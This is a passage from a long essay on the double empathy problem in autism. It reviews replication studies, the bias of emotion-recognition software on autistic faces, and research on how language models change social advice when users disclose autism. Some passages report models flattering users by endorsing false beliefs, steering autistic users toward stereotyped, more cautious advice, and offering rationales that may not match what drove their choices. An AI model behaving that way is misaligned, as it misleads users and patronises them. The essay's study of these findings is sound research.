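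In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested communication directly in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. They used diffusion chains, in which a researcher tells a story to the first person, who retells it to the second, and so on. The 72 participants formed chains of eight. Some chains had only autistic people, some had only non-autistic people, and the rest alternated between the two.

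All the chains lost details. The autistic chains kept about as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, but the mixed chains lost significantly more, and people in them reported less rapport with their partners. This was good evidence for Milton's thesis, because if autistic people communicated badly in general, the all-autistic chains should have done worst.

But 72 people in chains of eight make only nine chains, three of each kind. Scores within a chain are not independent, because if the second person forgets that the story had a bear in it, nobody later in the chain can mention the bear. The analysis appears to have treated all 72 scores as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it was. One or two forgetful people near the start of the mixed chains could have produced much of the difference.

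*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes how a larger team repeated the experiment at universities in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. It is a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the study plan before the researchers collected any data and committed to publishing whatever the result. The 311 participants formed 54 chains, usually of six people, with 18 chains of each kind. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. The researchers told only two-thirds of the chains who was autistic. Their analysis accounted for the links between people in the same chain.

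This time the mixed chains did as well as the others. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain, by about eight to one for the story and 125 to one for the factual passage. The researchers had planned a sample with a 95% chance of detecting an effect a third smaller than the original, so the experiment was probably large enough to detect one.

One part of the 2020 result did hold up. Overall, the autistic chains passed on about as much information as the non-autistic chains, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to communicate. Details of the fictional story disappeared slightly faster in the autistic chains, but nobody had predicted this difference, it was only just significant, and it didn't appear with the factual passage.

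The results for rapport were less favourable to the thesis. Among those telling the story, people in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher on a 0 to 500 scale than people in mixed chains, and 33 points higher than people in autistic chains. Autistic people who talked to each other therefore reported hardly more rapport than people in mixed chains. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's discussion section that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people.

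Knowing who is autistic may make an encounter a little more pleasant without making it more accurate. When told, listeners gave ratings about 20 points higher and storytellers about 18 points higher, although the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Being told made no clear difference to how much information people passed on.

Crompton and colleagues offer several reasons why the mixed chains might have done better than in 2020. The new participants varied more in age, gender and ethnicity, which could have hidden the effect of neurotype. They were also younger, and younger autistic people may mask more, which could make a mixed conversation go smoothly but be hard on the person masking. The researchers didn't measure masking, so this is speculation. Retelling a passage is also easier than much of everyday conversation. The manager's remark about the figures caused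 trouble because of what it implied, whereas people in a chain can repeat a sentence perfectly without working out what the speaker wants.

A further experiment seems at first to support the replication independently. In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave chains of people a puzzle of 24 connected wedges. The first person watched a video of someone twisting it into the shape of a dog, practised for a minute, and then showed the next person how. Again, the number of wedges that ended up in the right place did not differ significantly between autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains, and people in all three gave their own performance similar ratings.

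However, the two experiments almost certainly used the same people. Both took place at the same three universities over nearly the same months, each with 54 chains. Both papers report 154 autistic participants with an average age of 28.68, of whom 51.3% were women and 30.52% non-binary. The non-autistic groups differ by one person. The puzzle extends the result to a task that uses less language, but it doesn't show that a new set of autistic and non-autistic people would get on equally well. If this sample was unusual, for example because its members were good at masking, both results would have the same problem.

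### Does mismatch cause the misunderstanding?

If non-autistic people misread autistic people, a mismatch between the two groups may not be the cause. The best test has autistic and non-autistic people each read members of both groups. If mismatch is the cause, each group should read its own members more accurately than it reads the other group.

Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic people to animate triangles so that one appeared to coax, mock, seduce or surprise the other, then showed the animations to both groups. According to Cheang and colleagues' summary, non-autistic viewers were better at interpreting animations by non-autistic people, but autistic viewers did equally well with both. A mismatch between the groups would predict the first result, but it would also predict that autistic viewers would be better at interpreting animations by autistic people.

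Milton's point about unequal experience could explain why autistic viewers read both groups' animations about equally well, since they may have spent their lives practising reading non-autistic people. But the same result could also arise if the autistic animations were harder for everyone and autistic viewers' familiarity offset the difficulty.

Cheang and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Brewer and others that is harder to reconcile with the mismatch account. Non-autistic observers were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic people's faces than in photographs of non-autistic people's, but autistic observers had just as much trouble with the autistic faces. Perhaps autistic people's expressions vary so much that there is no common style for other autistic people to recognise. In the Brunel study, too, viewers with more autistic traits were no better than others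 at following the autistic narrators, though a high score on a trait questionnaire doesn't mean that someone is autistic.

The strongest evidence that the misreading is mutual comes from research on movement. Crompton and colleagues cite studies in which autistic and non-autistic observers each predicted the actions of their own group better than those of the other. But predicting someone's movements is very different from knowing whether they are upset.

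Differences in conversational style might lead autistic and non-autistic people to misread each other. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* reports that autistic pairs leave longer silences between turns than non-autistic pairs, although pairs vary a good deal. *Communication in Autistic Adults* describes a study in which non-autistic pairs had higher rapport when they used more eye contact and listening signals such as "mm-hm", while autistic pairs had higher rapport when they used less of these. A quiet listener who looks away could therefore put one person at ease but seem bored to another. In *There is just too much going on there*, autistic adults described misinterpreting other people's emotions and having their own misinterpreted.

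But different habits don't always cause misunderstanding, because people can adjust to each other. The replication suggests that in a simple task, either people do adjust or the difference hardly matters.

### The dispute over the concept

The most detailed criticism of the double empathy problem appeared before the replication. In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue that the idea has a weak "derivation chain", meaning the steps from a theory to a definition, then to a way of measuring it, and then to a prediction that data could contradict. They think the first step already fails because researchers use "double empathy" for several different things, and they warn against applying the idea in practice until it is clearer.

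The same researchers explain the problem more plainly in *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, an article in The Conversation. By empathy they mean feeling what another person feels, not working out what that person thinks. They argue that double empathy theory confuses the two, and that many researchers who claim to study it don't measure empathy. Much of the research relies on people's reports of their own experience, and they think these reports may be incomplete. They also see no reliable evidence for the claim, now made by some researchers and doctors, that healthcare professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties.

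The diffusion chains illustrate their point, because retelling a story depends on memory, attention and clear speech, and a person could do it perfectly without caring about or understanding the storyteller's feelings. The 2020 result was therefore weaker evidence for double empathy than many people took it to be, and the failed replication is weaker evidence against it for the same reason.

*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard. Bollen's own review of autism research found 31 different conceptions of empathy in use, so the older theory that autistic people lack empathy has no clearer definition to build on. The older theory's measures may also be biased. A questionnaire that counts eye contact as a sign of concern will give a low score to a caring person who looks at the floor. The paper also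 argues that interviews and personal accounts are proper evidence about something as complex as empathy, and that the older theory has already harmed autistic people by portraying them as less than fully human.

They are right that the older theory deserves the same scrutiny. But its faults don't make Milton's thesis true, because both could be badly defined, or each could be right about some people. A theory can also be harmful and still be true. The harm is a good reason to demand strong evidence before telling anyone that they lack empathy, which seems to be the best use of the ethical argument.

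Part of their reply also makes the thesis harder to test. Bollen and van Grunsven suggest that when autistic people misunderstand each other, it may be because they grew up among non-autistic people and learned to mask or to follow the majority's norms. *All the workplace is a stage* similarly suggests that neurodivergent colleagues may judge even their conversations with each other by neurotypical standards. This may well be right, but if researchers count understanding between autistic people as support for the thesis and attribute any misunderstanding to the majority's influence, no result can count against it. To test the thesis, they would have to measure masking separately and predict in advance that pairs who mask less will understand each other better.

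According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton responded at the 2026 conference that the idea came from sociological theory rather than psychological science, and he agreed that it needs more refining. Its sociological origin is a fair defence of the original essay, which did not claim to describe a measurable quantity, but is less helpful to people who cite the idea as an established psychological finding.

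A later definition by Milton, quoted in *The social self*, describes a breakdown in understanding that "can happen between any two people" and is more likely between people with very different dispositions. This fits the suggestion that differences in age, gender and ethnicity obscured the effect of neurotype in the replication. Under this definition, neurotype is only one difference among many, so knowing that two people are both autistic may not help much in predicting whether they will understand each other.

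The first of the three claims has the strongest support. Bollen and van Grunsven note that even the critics accept that non-autistic people have difficulty empathising with autistic people. The experiments with filmed reactions and narratives also support it, though they showed few autistic people on screen. The second claim is well supported as a description of what many autistic people feel, but the replication found neither better communication nor clearly higher rapport in autistic chains than in mixed ones. The third remains possible; the studies of movement support it, but those of facial expressions do not.

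The first claim doesn't depend on the other two. A teacher who mistakes an autistic pupil's silence for sulking has misread the pupil, whether the cause is a mismatch between them or an expression that anyone would find hard to read. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is mismatch, an autistic colleague might interpret the silence correctly, and the teacher could learn to do so with practice. If the pupil's expressions are particular to that pupil, neither another autistic person nor a general course on autism will help much, and the teacher will have to get to know the pupil.

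## Does the double-empathy argument apply to machines?

The double-empathy argument applies partly to machines. Emotion software can misread autistic people more often than others because of the faces it has learned from, and users can misread an assistant. But there have been few direct tests on autistic people, most of them concern faces, and the most informative one suggests that training the software on autistic people's faces wouldn't be enough to fix the errors.

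### A training set in place of an upbringing

Milton's first premise is that people understand each other through shared experience and unwritten rules. An assistant had no childhood, so it has no neurotype in the sense that a person does. But it was trained on recordings, labels and text produced by people, and from this material it can learn some of the unwritten rules those people learned growing up.

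*Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fast walkers saw less anger in other people's fast movements than slow walkers did, presumably because each person used their own pace as the benchmark. For emotion software, the training set provides the benchmark. If nearly everyone in the set lowers their eyebrows when angry, the software learns to associate lowered eyebrows with anger.

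Milton's second premise is that autistic and non-autistic people bring different experience to a conversation. This matters for software only if they also express themselves differently. Keating and colleagues recorded the facial movements of 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness, and transferred them to a standard avatar so that face shape wouldn't affect the comparison. After adjusting for alexithymia, they found that the autistic participants used their mouths more and their eyebrows less to show anger. Their smiles were smaller and didn't reach the eyes.

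*Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech* (2026) compared autistic and non-autistic children who spoke Finnish, French or Slovak, and found that loudness varied more in the autistic children's speech. A voice model that associates changes in loudness with agitation might wrongly label an autistic child as agitated, though the study didn't test this.

These differences are good reason to expect errors, but only testing a particular system can show whether it makes them. The analogy with people is also weaker because a developer can retrain a model on autistic faces or adjust it to a single user, while a person can't go back and grow up among autistic people.

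### Tests on autistic faces

In *Children with autism spectrum disorder produce more ambiguous and less socially meaningful facial expressions* (2020), Grossard, Dapogny and colleagues filmed 157 non-autistic and 36 autistic French children posing joy, anger, sadness or a neutral face, either on request or by copying an animated character. Human judges rated how recognisable and credible each expression was, and the researchers kept only expressions that scored above 7 out of 10 for the intended emotion. They then trained a classifier on the non-autistic children and tested it on both groups.

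| Expression | Correct on non-autistic children | Correct on autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 87% | 68% |
| Happiness | 90% | 85% |
| Anger | 80% | 59% |
| Sadness | 56% | 44% |
| Overall | 82% | 69% |

The classifier was wrong about 18% of the time with non-autistic children and 31% of the time with autistic children. It mistook anger for joy in 19% of the autistic children's angry faces and 5% of the non-autistic children's. An assistant that made this mistake might reply cheerfully to an angry child.

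Unclear faces can't easily explain the gap, because the judges had rated every face in the test as a good example of its emotion. However, the judges knew which children were autistic and may have been lenient with them. The gap remained when the researchers compared the autistic children with non-autistic children of similar age, sex and city. The main limitation is that the children were posing, so "correct" meant the emotion they had been asked to show.

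Foster, Dunn and colleagues, in *Discrepancies between feeling and expressing*, came closer to testing felt emotion. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults reliving events that had made them mildly or strongly happy, sad or angry. The two groups reported feeling these emotions about equally strongly. iMotions software labelled mild expressions neutral more often for autistic adults and positive more often for non-autistic adults. The software treated the groups unequally, but this doesn't establish that it was wrong more often about autistic people, because some of the mild events were sad or annoying, and "positive" is a worse label for those than "neutral".

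Foster and colleagues also showed the recordings to 379 non-autistic observers. The observers recognised happiness better in the non-autistic adults but sadness and anger better in the autistic ones, and they thought the autistic adults' sadness and anger looked more intense. The software made different errors, leaning towards neutral when it read autistic faces. So we can't use experiments on human observers to predict which mistakes a machine will make.

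Other studies of facial expressions have mixed results. *Group Differences in Facial Emotion Expression in Autism* (2019) found that a classifier's overall accuracy differed between 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic young people. *Automatic recognition of posed facial expression of emotion in individuals with autism*, with 144 autistic and 41 non-autistic participants, found differences in the facial movements for happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, but not for anger or sadness. However, *Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations* cites a study in which a commercial program detected happy expressions about equally well in autistic and non-autistic children. Grossard and colleagues' classifier also came closest to treating the two groups equally on happiness.

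Some developers test only on autistic people, so their results cannot reveal a gap in accuracy between autistic and non-autistic people. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (2025) reports that two off-the-shelf programs for reading facial emotion agreed with a psychologist's labels 67% and 72% of the time. The psychologist's set had 61 images after some hard-to-label ones were removed, yet neither percentage matches a whole number of images out of 61. Both match a whole number out of 82, so the scores may come from a different set.

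Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, may do much better than these older programs. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how well such models agree with psychology experts who rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions. The people in these portraits have no feelings and no neurotype, so even a perfect score would not show how a model treats autistic users.

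### Voice and text

The evidence on voices is thinner. *Evaluating the Impact of Voice Activity Detection on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022) tested models on 17 hours of recordings of 25 autistic children, some of whom spoke little or not at all. Five experts rated how positive or negative and how calm or excited each child seemed. The best model's concordance with their ratings was only 0.263 out of 1. The study had no non-autistic comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from autistic speech and how much from background noise, other speakers and the shortage of child speech.

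For assistants that people type to, the most relevant test would compare emotion inferences with what autistic and non-autistic writers say they felt. The nearest available result is from a different task, detecting AI-written text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a 2019 detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

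The gap is four or five posts per thousand. The groups are approximate because autistic people also post in general forums. Chambers and Kelley expected AI-like text to be more predictable and more uniform in sentence length, but the autism-forum posts weren't, on average, so the cause of the extra flags is unclear. The result shows that a text classifier can make more errors on text by people who write differently, but not that an assistant will mistake an autistic user's directness for anger.

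### Better autism classification is not better emotion inference

In a study published in *JMIR AI* in November 2026, Rasool and Washington used software to assign facial expressions to seven emotion classes in 100 home videos, half of autistic and half of neurotypical people. Where the software's confidence fell below a set threshold, or it could make no prediction, crowd workers supplied the annotation instead. The researchers then used the combined features to classify each video as showing an autistic person or not. The study could easily be mistaken for evidence that humans read autistic faces correctly where software fails.

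The study measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen autistic person's video gets a higher autism score than a randomly chosen neurotypical person's. Guessing gives 0.5. The system scored 0.54 with the software's features alone and 0.76 with human help. At the strictest threshold, humans replaced 597 of 1,000 frames.

The study did not measure whether the software or the crowd workers were right about what anyone felt. Errors in the human labels could even have improved the classification. If the workers mistook contented autistic faces for neutral ones but read neurotypical faces correctly, the label "neutral" would help identify autism, and the misreading would raise the AUROC. Rasool and Washington call their findings exploratory and acknowledge that they don't isolate the effect of replacing software features with human ones.

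### When the user misreads the assistant

Milton's thesis is about mutual misunderstanding, so the analogy also requires users to misread assistants. A colleague who says "That sounds exhausting" has usually been listening and may offer to help. A language model can produce the same sentence because similar sentences often follow messages like the user's. A user who takes the model's sentence as a sign of care is applying a rule that works fairly well with people.

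Some of the experiments on responsive assistants fit this explanation. Participants in Brun and colleagues' study trusted the emotion-sensitive chatbot more, although it was no more useful, and PAIR's users felt understood whether or not its estimates were accurate. In both cases, the style of a reply seems to have influenced people's beliefs about the system that produced it.

There is less evidence that users mistake agreement for confirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models more often endorsed a user's false belief, but they tested the models' answers, not whether anyone was persuaded. A user who asks three times whether to resign, and hears each time that the plan makes sense, may feel that three opinions support it, even though the replies may only repeat what the user put into the question.

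None of these findings shows that autistic users are more gullible than other users, and they could plausibly be more or less so. Someone who takes "I understand" literally might believe it, or might ask what exactly the assistant has understood. Someone whom other people have often misread might be quicker to check whether the assistant has understood them. A fair test would give autistic and non-autistic users the same correct and incorrect answers, in warm and plain versions, and count how often each group accepted the incorrect ones. It would also need to account for loneliness and experience with chatbots, which could affect trust regardless of neurotype.

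Milton describes a mutual failure, in which two people each miss the other's point of view. Even if both kinds of error are common, they aren't mutual in this sense. A user can be wrong about how an assistant works, but nobody has shown that the assistant has feelings that the user could overlook. The user is also the one who suffers the consequences when the conversation goes wrong.

### How users can make a poor system look accurate

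People who are often misread may change how they express themselves. The science site Refractor quotes an autistic study participant who needed "quite a few years of therapy and training" to understand that people expect a smile from someone who is happy. Other participants described suppressing their natural expressions to avoid stigma. They were adapting to people, but users could adapt to software in the same way, as some parents did when they exaggerated their expressions for Superpower Glass.

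Software can also deliberately train people's facial expressions. Keating and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which a program rewarded participants for moving the right facial muscles. Those who got better at recognising other people's emotions also learned to make their own expressions more distinct.

Suppose an assistant correctly reads the emotions of 70 out of 100 users. Of the other 30, 15 learn to exaggerate until it reads them correctly, ten switch the feature off, and five are still misread. A month later, the assistant is right about 85 of the 90 remaining users, or 94%. In this invented example, measured accuracy rises by 24 percentage points without any change to the software.

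If the developer then trains the next version on recordings of those 90 users, it will learn their exaggerated expressions. A new user who doesn't exaggerate may fare worse than with the previous version, and the developer's figures will make this look like the user's fault.

Researchers can produce a similar effect by discarding difficult examples. Grossard and colleagues' quality threshold removed 51% of the non-autistic children's images and 59% of the autistic children's. This was sensible because a classifier can't learn anger from a face that doesn't show it. But users of a real assistant will also make faces like those the judges rejected, so its accuracy would probably be lower than the published figures for both groups.

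Developers could look for this problem by comparing recordings from a user's first day with later ones, counting the people who switched the feature off, and asking the rest whether they had changed how they talk. Some changes are harmless, such as typing "I'm annoyed", which takes little effort and gives the assistant better information than a guess would. Acting cheerful for a camera all day is closer to masking.

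### Who gets the blame

Milton's last premise is that the majority takes its own expectations as normal and blames the autistic person when communication fails. This can happen with machines too. Grossard and colleagues conclude that autistic children have more difficulty producing meaningful expressions, but the same error rates could also mean that a classifier trained on non-autistic children is worse at recognizing autistic children's expressions. Their wording has some basis, because the judges also gave the autistic children's expressions somewhat lower ratings. But a child's mother may clearly understand an expression that strangers and software misidentify.

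This kind of blame is more likely when researchers treat the software as neutral. *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults* used a program called FaceReader as a benchmark for how well people recognise emotions. The program performed only about as well as the non-autistic participants, so the researchers warn against treating its output as an objective measure.

Language models can also learn the assumption from text. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) found that at least some models treat communication breakdowns as one-sided and autistic people as socially dependent on non-autistic peers, which could bias the models' advice.

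But a developer can design a system to counter this assumption. *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that helps neurotypical users practise talking with autistic partners by displaying the partner's stress and suggesting possible causes. In an experiment with 30 people, those who had the coach became less likely to attribute difficulties to autistic "deficits", while those without it became more likely to. The experiment measured users' attitudes, so we don't know whether the coach would interpret a real autistic colleague correctly.

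### Would training on autistic people help?

The problems described so far don't depend on the disputed claim that autistic people understand each other better. Even if autistic people find each other just as hard to read, software can make more errors on autistic faces, users can mistake warmth for care, and people can blame the autistic person for a machine's mistake. The claim does matter for one proposed remedy, training an assistant on data from autistic people so that it reads them as another autistic person supposedly would.

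Grossard and colleagues in effect tested this by training a classifier only on autistic children. This is a cleaner test than any experiment with people could be, because every human observer has seen non-autistic faces. If mismatch were the whole problem, this classifier should have been about as accurate on other autistic children as the first classifier, trained on non-autistic children, was on non-autistic children (82%). Its accuracy was 66%, slightly lower than the first classifier's on autistic children, and its accuracy on happiness was 70% instead of 85%.

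The classifier trained on autistic children had only 332 images to learn from, compared with 1,845 for the other. But when the researchers trained classifiers on similarly small groups of non-autistic children, only the results for sadness changed. They conclude that autistic people don't share a particular way of producing expressions. This agrees with *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (Brewer, Biotti and colleagues, 2015), which found that autistic observers also had trouble reading autistic faces. A modern model trained on thousands of autistic people might still find patterns that a small classifier missed.

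Autistic people differ from one another, so applying the same correction to all of their expressions is risky. Bangerter, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Automated recognition of spontaneous facial expression in individuals with autism spectrum disorder*, used software to measure smiling while 124 autistic and 41 non-autistic people watched funny videos. The autistic group smiled less on average, but a subgroup of 35 smiled more intensely than the non-autistic group. An assistant that assumed autistic users were happier than they looked would overestimate the amusement of people like these 35.

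Learning from one person at a time is more promising. In *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) worked with 35 autistic children in Japan and Serbia who each spent about 25 minutes with a robot. They compared a single model for the whole group with a version adjusted to each child. The personalised version did significantly better for 24 children on valence, 23 on arousal and 31 on engagement. It did worse for some others, including two Japanese girls for whom it had too little data.

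The training and test data for each child appear to come from the same session, so the personalised model's advantage might not last until the following week. The labels came from five adults who watched the recordings and agreed only moderately with each other. The model therefore learned how those adults interpreted each child, which may differ from what the child felt. A user who tells an assistant "I'm not angry, I just write short messages" gives their own account of their feelings, which these labels lacked, but the correction helps only if the assistant remembers and applies it next time.

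## Whose norms do assistants apply?

An assistant's standards for good advice come from the people who wrote its training text, rated its replies and drafted its rules. When a user says they are autistic, the advice often changes, but it tends to become more cautious whether or not the user wants that. The best evidence comes from tests of models released in 2024 and early 2025, and tests of later models have been narrower.

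### How norms get into a language model

Suppose a user writes, "My coworkers are going for drinks and I'm tired. Should I go?" To answer, an assistant has to rely on interpretive norms, as a person would. "I'm tired" could be a fact to weigh or a request for permission to stay home. The drinks could be a chance to make friends or an ordeal.

A model first learns such norms from its training text, which also contains ideas about autism, many of them from people who are not autistic. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that language models perpetuate myths about autism more than people do.

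Human ratings come next, and they set the standard for replies much as annotators' labels do for an emotion classifier. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train a second model to give each reply a score, *r*, that predicts their choices. A common formula is:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose nine in ten raters prefer a gentle hint and one in ten prefers a blunt answer. The formula fits these preferences if the hint scores about 2.2 points higher. An assistant trained to earn high scores will then hint almost every time, even to people who prefer blunt answers. It can adapt to them only if something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users and its training has taught it how to respond to that difference.

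In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) argue that training models on ratings builds in neurotypical norms. They asked ten open models, most of them small, to rewrite Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person addressing other neurotypical people. Most models wrote nearly the same thing both times, and one left the autistic version blank. These models had evidently learned little about how autistic people write. But the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after it was trained on ratings, so the cause could equally be the text it learned from earlier.

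Some companies also write rules, and OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and public feedback has led to many revisions. The latest came on 18 August (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Some rules are fixed and others are defaults. A user can override the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only by asking explicitly, but context alone can change the assistant's tone and style. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) counted a user's history as context and said it preferred flexible rules because they avoid paternalism. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) added that personalisation should never override the firmer principles.

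Under these rules, an assistant may change its tone when a user says "I'm autistic", even if the user doesn't ask it to. It is less clear how the assistant may change its advice, because whether to go for drinks is neither a question of fact nor a matter of style.

An assistant's default tone is also somebody's choice. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the default as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", which suits many people but isn't neutral.

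### What changes when a user discloses autism

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how disclosure affects social advice. The researchers started with 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier research: that they have poor social skills, or are introverted, difficult, dangerous, unusually intelligent or unintelligent, weird, obsessive, uninterested in romance, unemotional, creative, honest or mean. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. In the one for "introverted", a tired employee had to decide whether to join coworkers for drinks.

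Six models then wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, making 1,440 scenarios. The same models answered every scenario ten times with a statement such as "I am autistic" and ten times without it. They also answered with statements of the stereotypical trait and of its opposite, such as "introverted" and "extroverted". This produced about 345,000 responses. The models were GPT‑4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek‑V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B, all released between July 2024 and April 2025.

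Disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Four stereotypes accounted for most of the large changes:

| Stereotype | What models recommended more often after disclosure | Models with a significant change | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Declining a social invitation | 6 of 6 | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Obsessive | Choosing a familiar favourite over something new | 6 of 6 | 0.73 (DeepSeek‑V3) |
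| Uninterested in romance | Staying at home instead of going on a date | 5 of 6 | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Dangerous | Letting a conflict go | 5 of 6 | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

The largest gap shows how the measure works. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline the invitation 74.4% of the time when they disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when they didn't. The researchers divided the difference by the larger figure:

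(74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79

The gap is a relative measure, so even a change from 1% to 5% would give a similarly large gap of 0.80. Here the absolute change was also large, at almost 59 percentage points. The share of responses advising the user to stay home rose from roughly one in six to three in four, and the only difference was a statement that the user was autistic.

Neither percentage is the correct one. A noisy bar after a long day may well be harder on some autistic people than on their colleagues, so 15.5% could be too low for them. The format also forced each model to choose A or B, whereas a real assistant could suggest going for half an hour. The experiment therefore shows that the models tended to advise caution after disclosure, but not how often a real user would get bad advice.

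### Why stereotypes explain only part of it

The obvious explanation is that the models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted" or "obsessive". Wohn and colleagues could check this because they had also stated the traits directly. If this is right, disclosing autism should have the largest effect in scenarios where those traits matter most.

The two effects were correlated for some stereotypes. The correlation reached 0.60 for Gemini in the "obsessive" scenarios and 0.55 for Claude in the "introverted" ones. But averaged over all the stereotypes, the correlations ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. Even a correlation of 0.33 would account for only about 11% of the variation between scenarios.

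The "dangerous" scenarios fit the explanation worst. In a typical one, the user asked whether to confront a stranger who had bumped into them. Three models were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves dangerous, and only one was less likely to. The models generally recommended confrontation less often when users disclosed autism. So most of these models weren't treating autistic users as dangerous, and seem instead to have treated them as people who should avoid trouble.

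Chance probably lowered the correlations somewhat. With ten answers per condition, a model that recommends an option half the time could easily do so three times in one batch and seven in the next. Stereotypes may therefore explain more than the correlations show, but they can't explain advice that moves in the opposite direction.

Wohn and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is also involved, with the models predicting that an autistic user would like permission to stay at home. Or the models may respond more cautiously to anyone who mentions a diagnosis. These causes call for different remedies, since removing stereotypes about autism wouldn't make the models less cautious about diagnoses in general. Repeating the test with users who disclose something irrelevant, such as asthma, could help distinguish the causes.

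*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave harmless tasks to agents built on GPT‑5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2. Adding a chronic illness or a physical disability to a short user biography made no significant difference to the agents' performance. This is slight evidence against a general habit of treating users differently when they disclose a condition. But carrying out tasks is very different from giving social advice, and the experiment didn't cover autism.

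### Protected or infantilised

Wohn and colleagues also showed examples of the advice, with and without disclosure, to 11 autistic adults in the United States. The first author, who conducted the interviews, is autistic too.

Participants disagreed about the models' caution. One "really appreciated" it and didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another felt affirmed because the model seemed to consider more than was already on their mind. But one participant compared the advice to being told to hold back and blend in, and said, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." When a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one participant was furious and feared "really negative effects on the person", while another thought the answer made some sense. Some people found the caution helpful in one scenario and patronising in another.

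The paper quotes three people who defended the cautious advice and two who strongly objected to it, but does not report how many in the whole group held each view. The three defenders all used chatbots at least a few times a week. One objector never used them, and the other used them a few times a month. Regular users may have learned to treat advice as one opinion among several, or people who dislike such advice may avoid chatbots, but with only five people the pattern could easily be chance.

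Explanations also affected participants' judgments. When they had seen only bar charts of the models' choices, many assumed the reasoning was condescending. Some judged the choices less harshly after reading the rationale, which might mention the user's comfort. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, so a considerate rationale can make a stereotyped decision easier to accept.

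### A simulated group project

A model's assumptions can show in the characters it writes as well as in its advice. Sohyeon Park and colleagues looked for them there in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*. They had GPT‑4o mini, from July 2024, play four students who had an afternoon to finish a group assignment. One student in each simulation was autistic, and the other three knew it. The researchers ran 120 simulations and made each character the autistic student in 30 of them. After every conversation, they questioned the two characters involved.

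The non-autistic characters reported difficulties with an autistic partner 58% of the time and with another non-autistic partner 43% of the time. In 77% of conversations, they said they had treated the autistic student differently because of autism. The autistic characters, however, rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10 and the extent to which they were treated differently at only 2.2 out of 10. The model's explanations of these answers described the non-autistic students as patient helpers who checked on their classmate's comfort, and the autistic student as easily overwhelmed and grateful for the help. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

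The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When the researchers asked the non-autistic characters whether they had difficulties *because of* their partner's autism, the figure fell from 58% to 35%. Some of the difficulties may have had other causes, or the model may avoid attributing difficulties to autism when a question names it. The autistic characters said yes 76% of the time when asked whether they had difficulties because their partner was not autistic.

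The set-up probably encouraged some of this. Each simulation labelled one student, told everyone about the label, and then asked whether it had made a difference. A model might produce similar stories about a student labelled as shy or as new to the country, but no simulation tested this. The gratitude is harder to attribute to the questions, because nobody asked the autistic characters whether they were thankful.

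### Instructions against masking

Developers could try to correct a model's assumptions by telling it about the user or by telling it what to do. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) compared the two approaches using a benchmark called NDBench. It tested the chat version of GPT‑5, a model family from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026.

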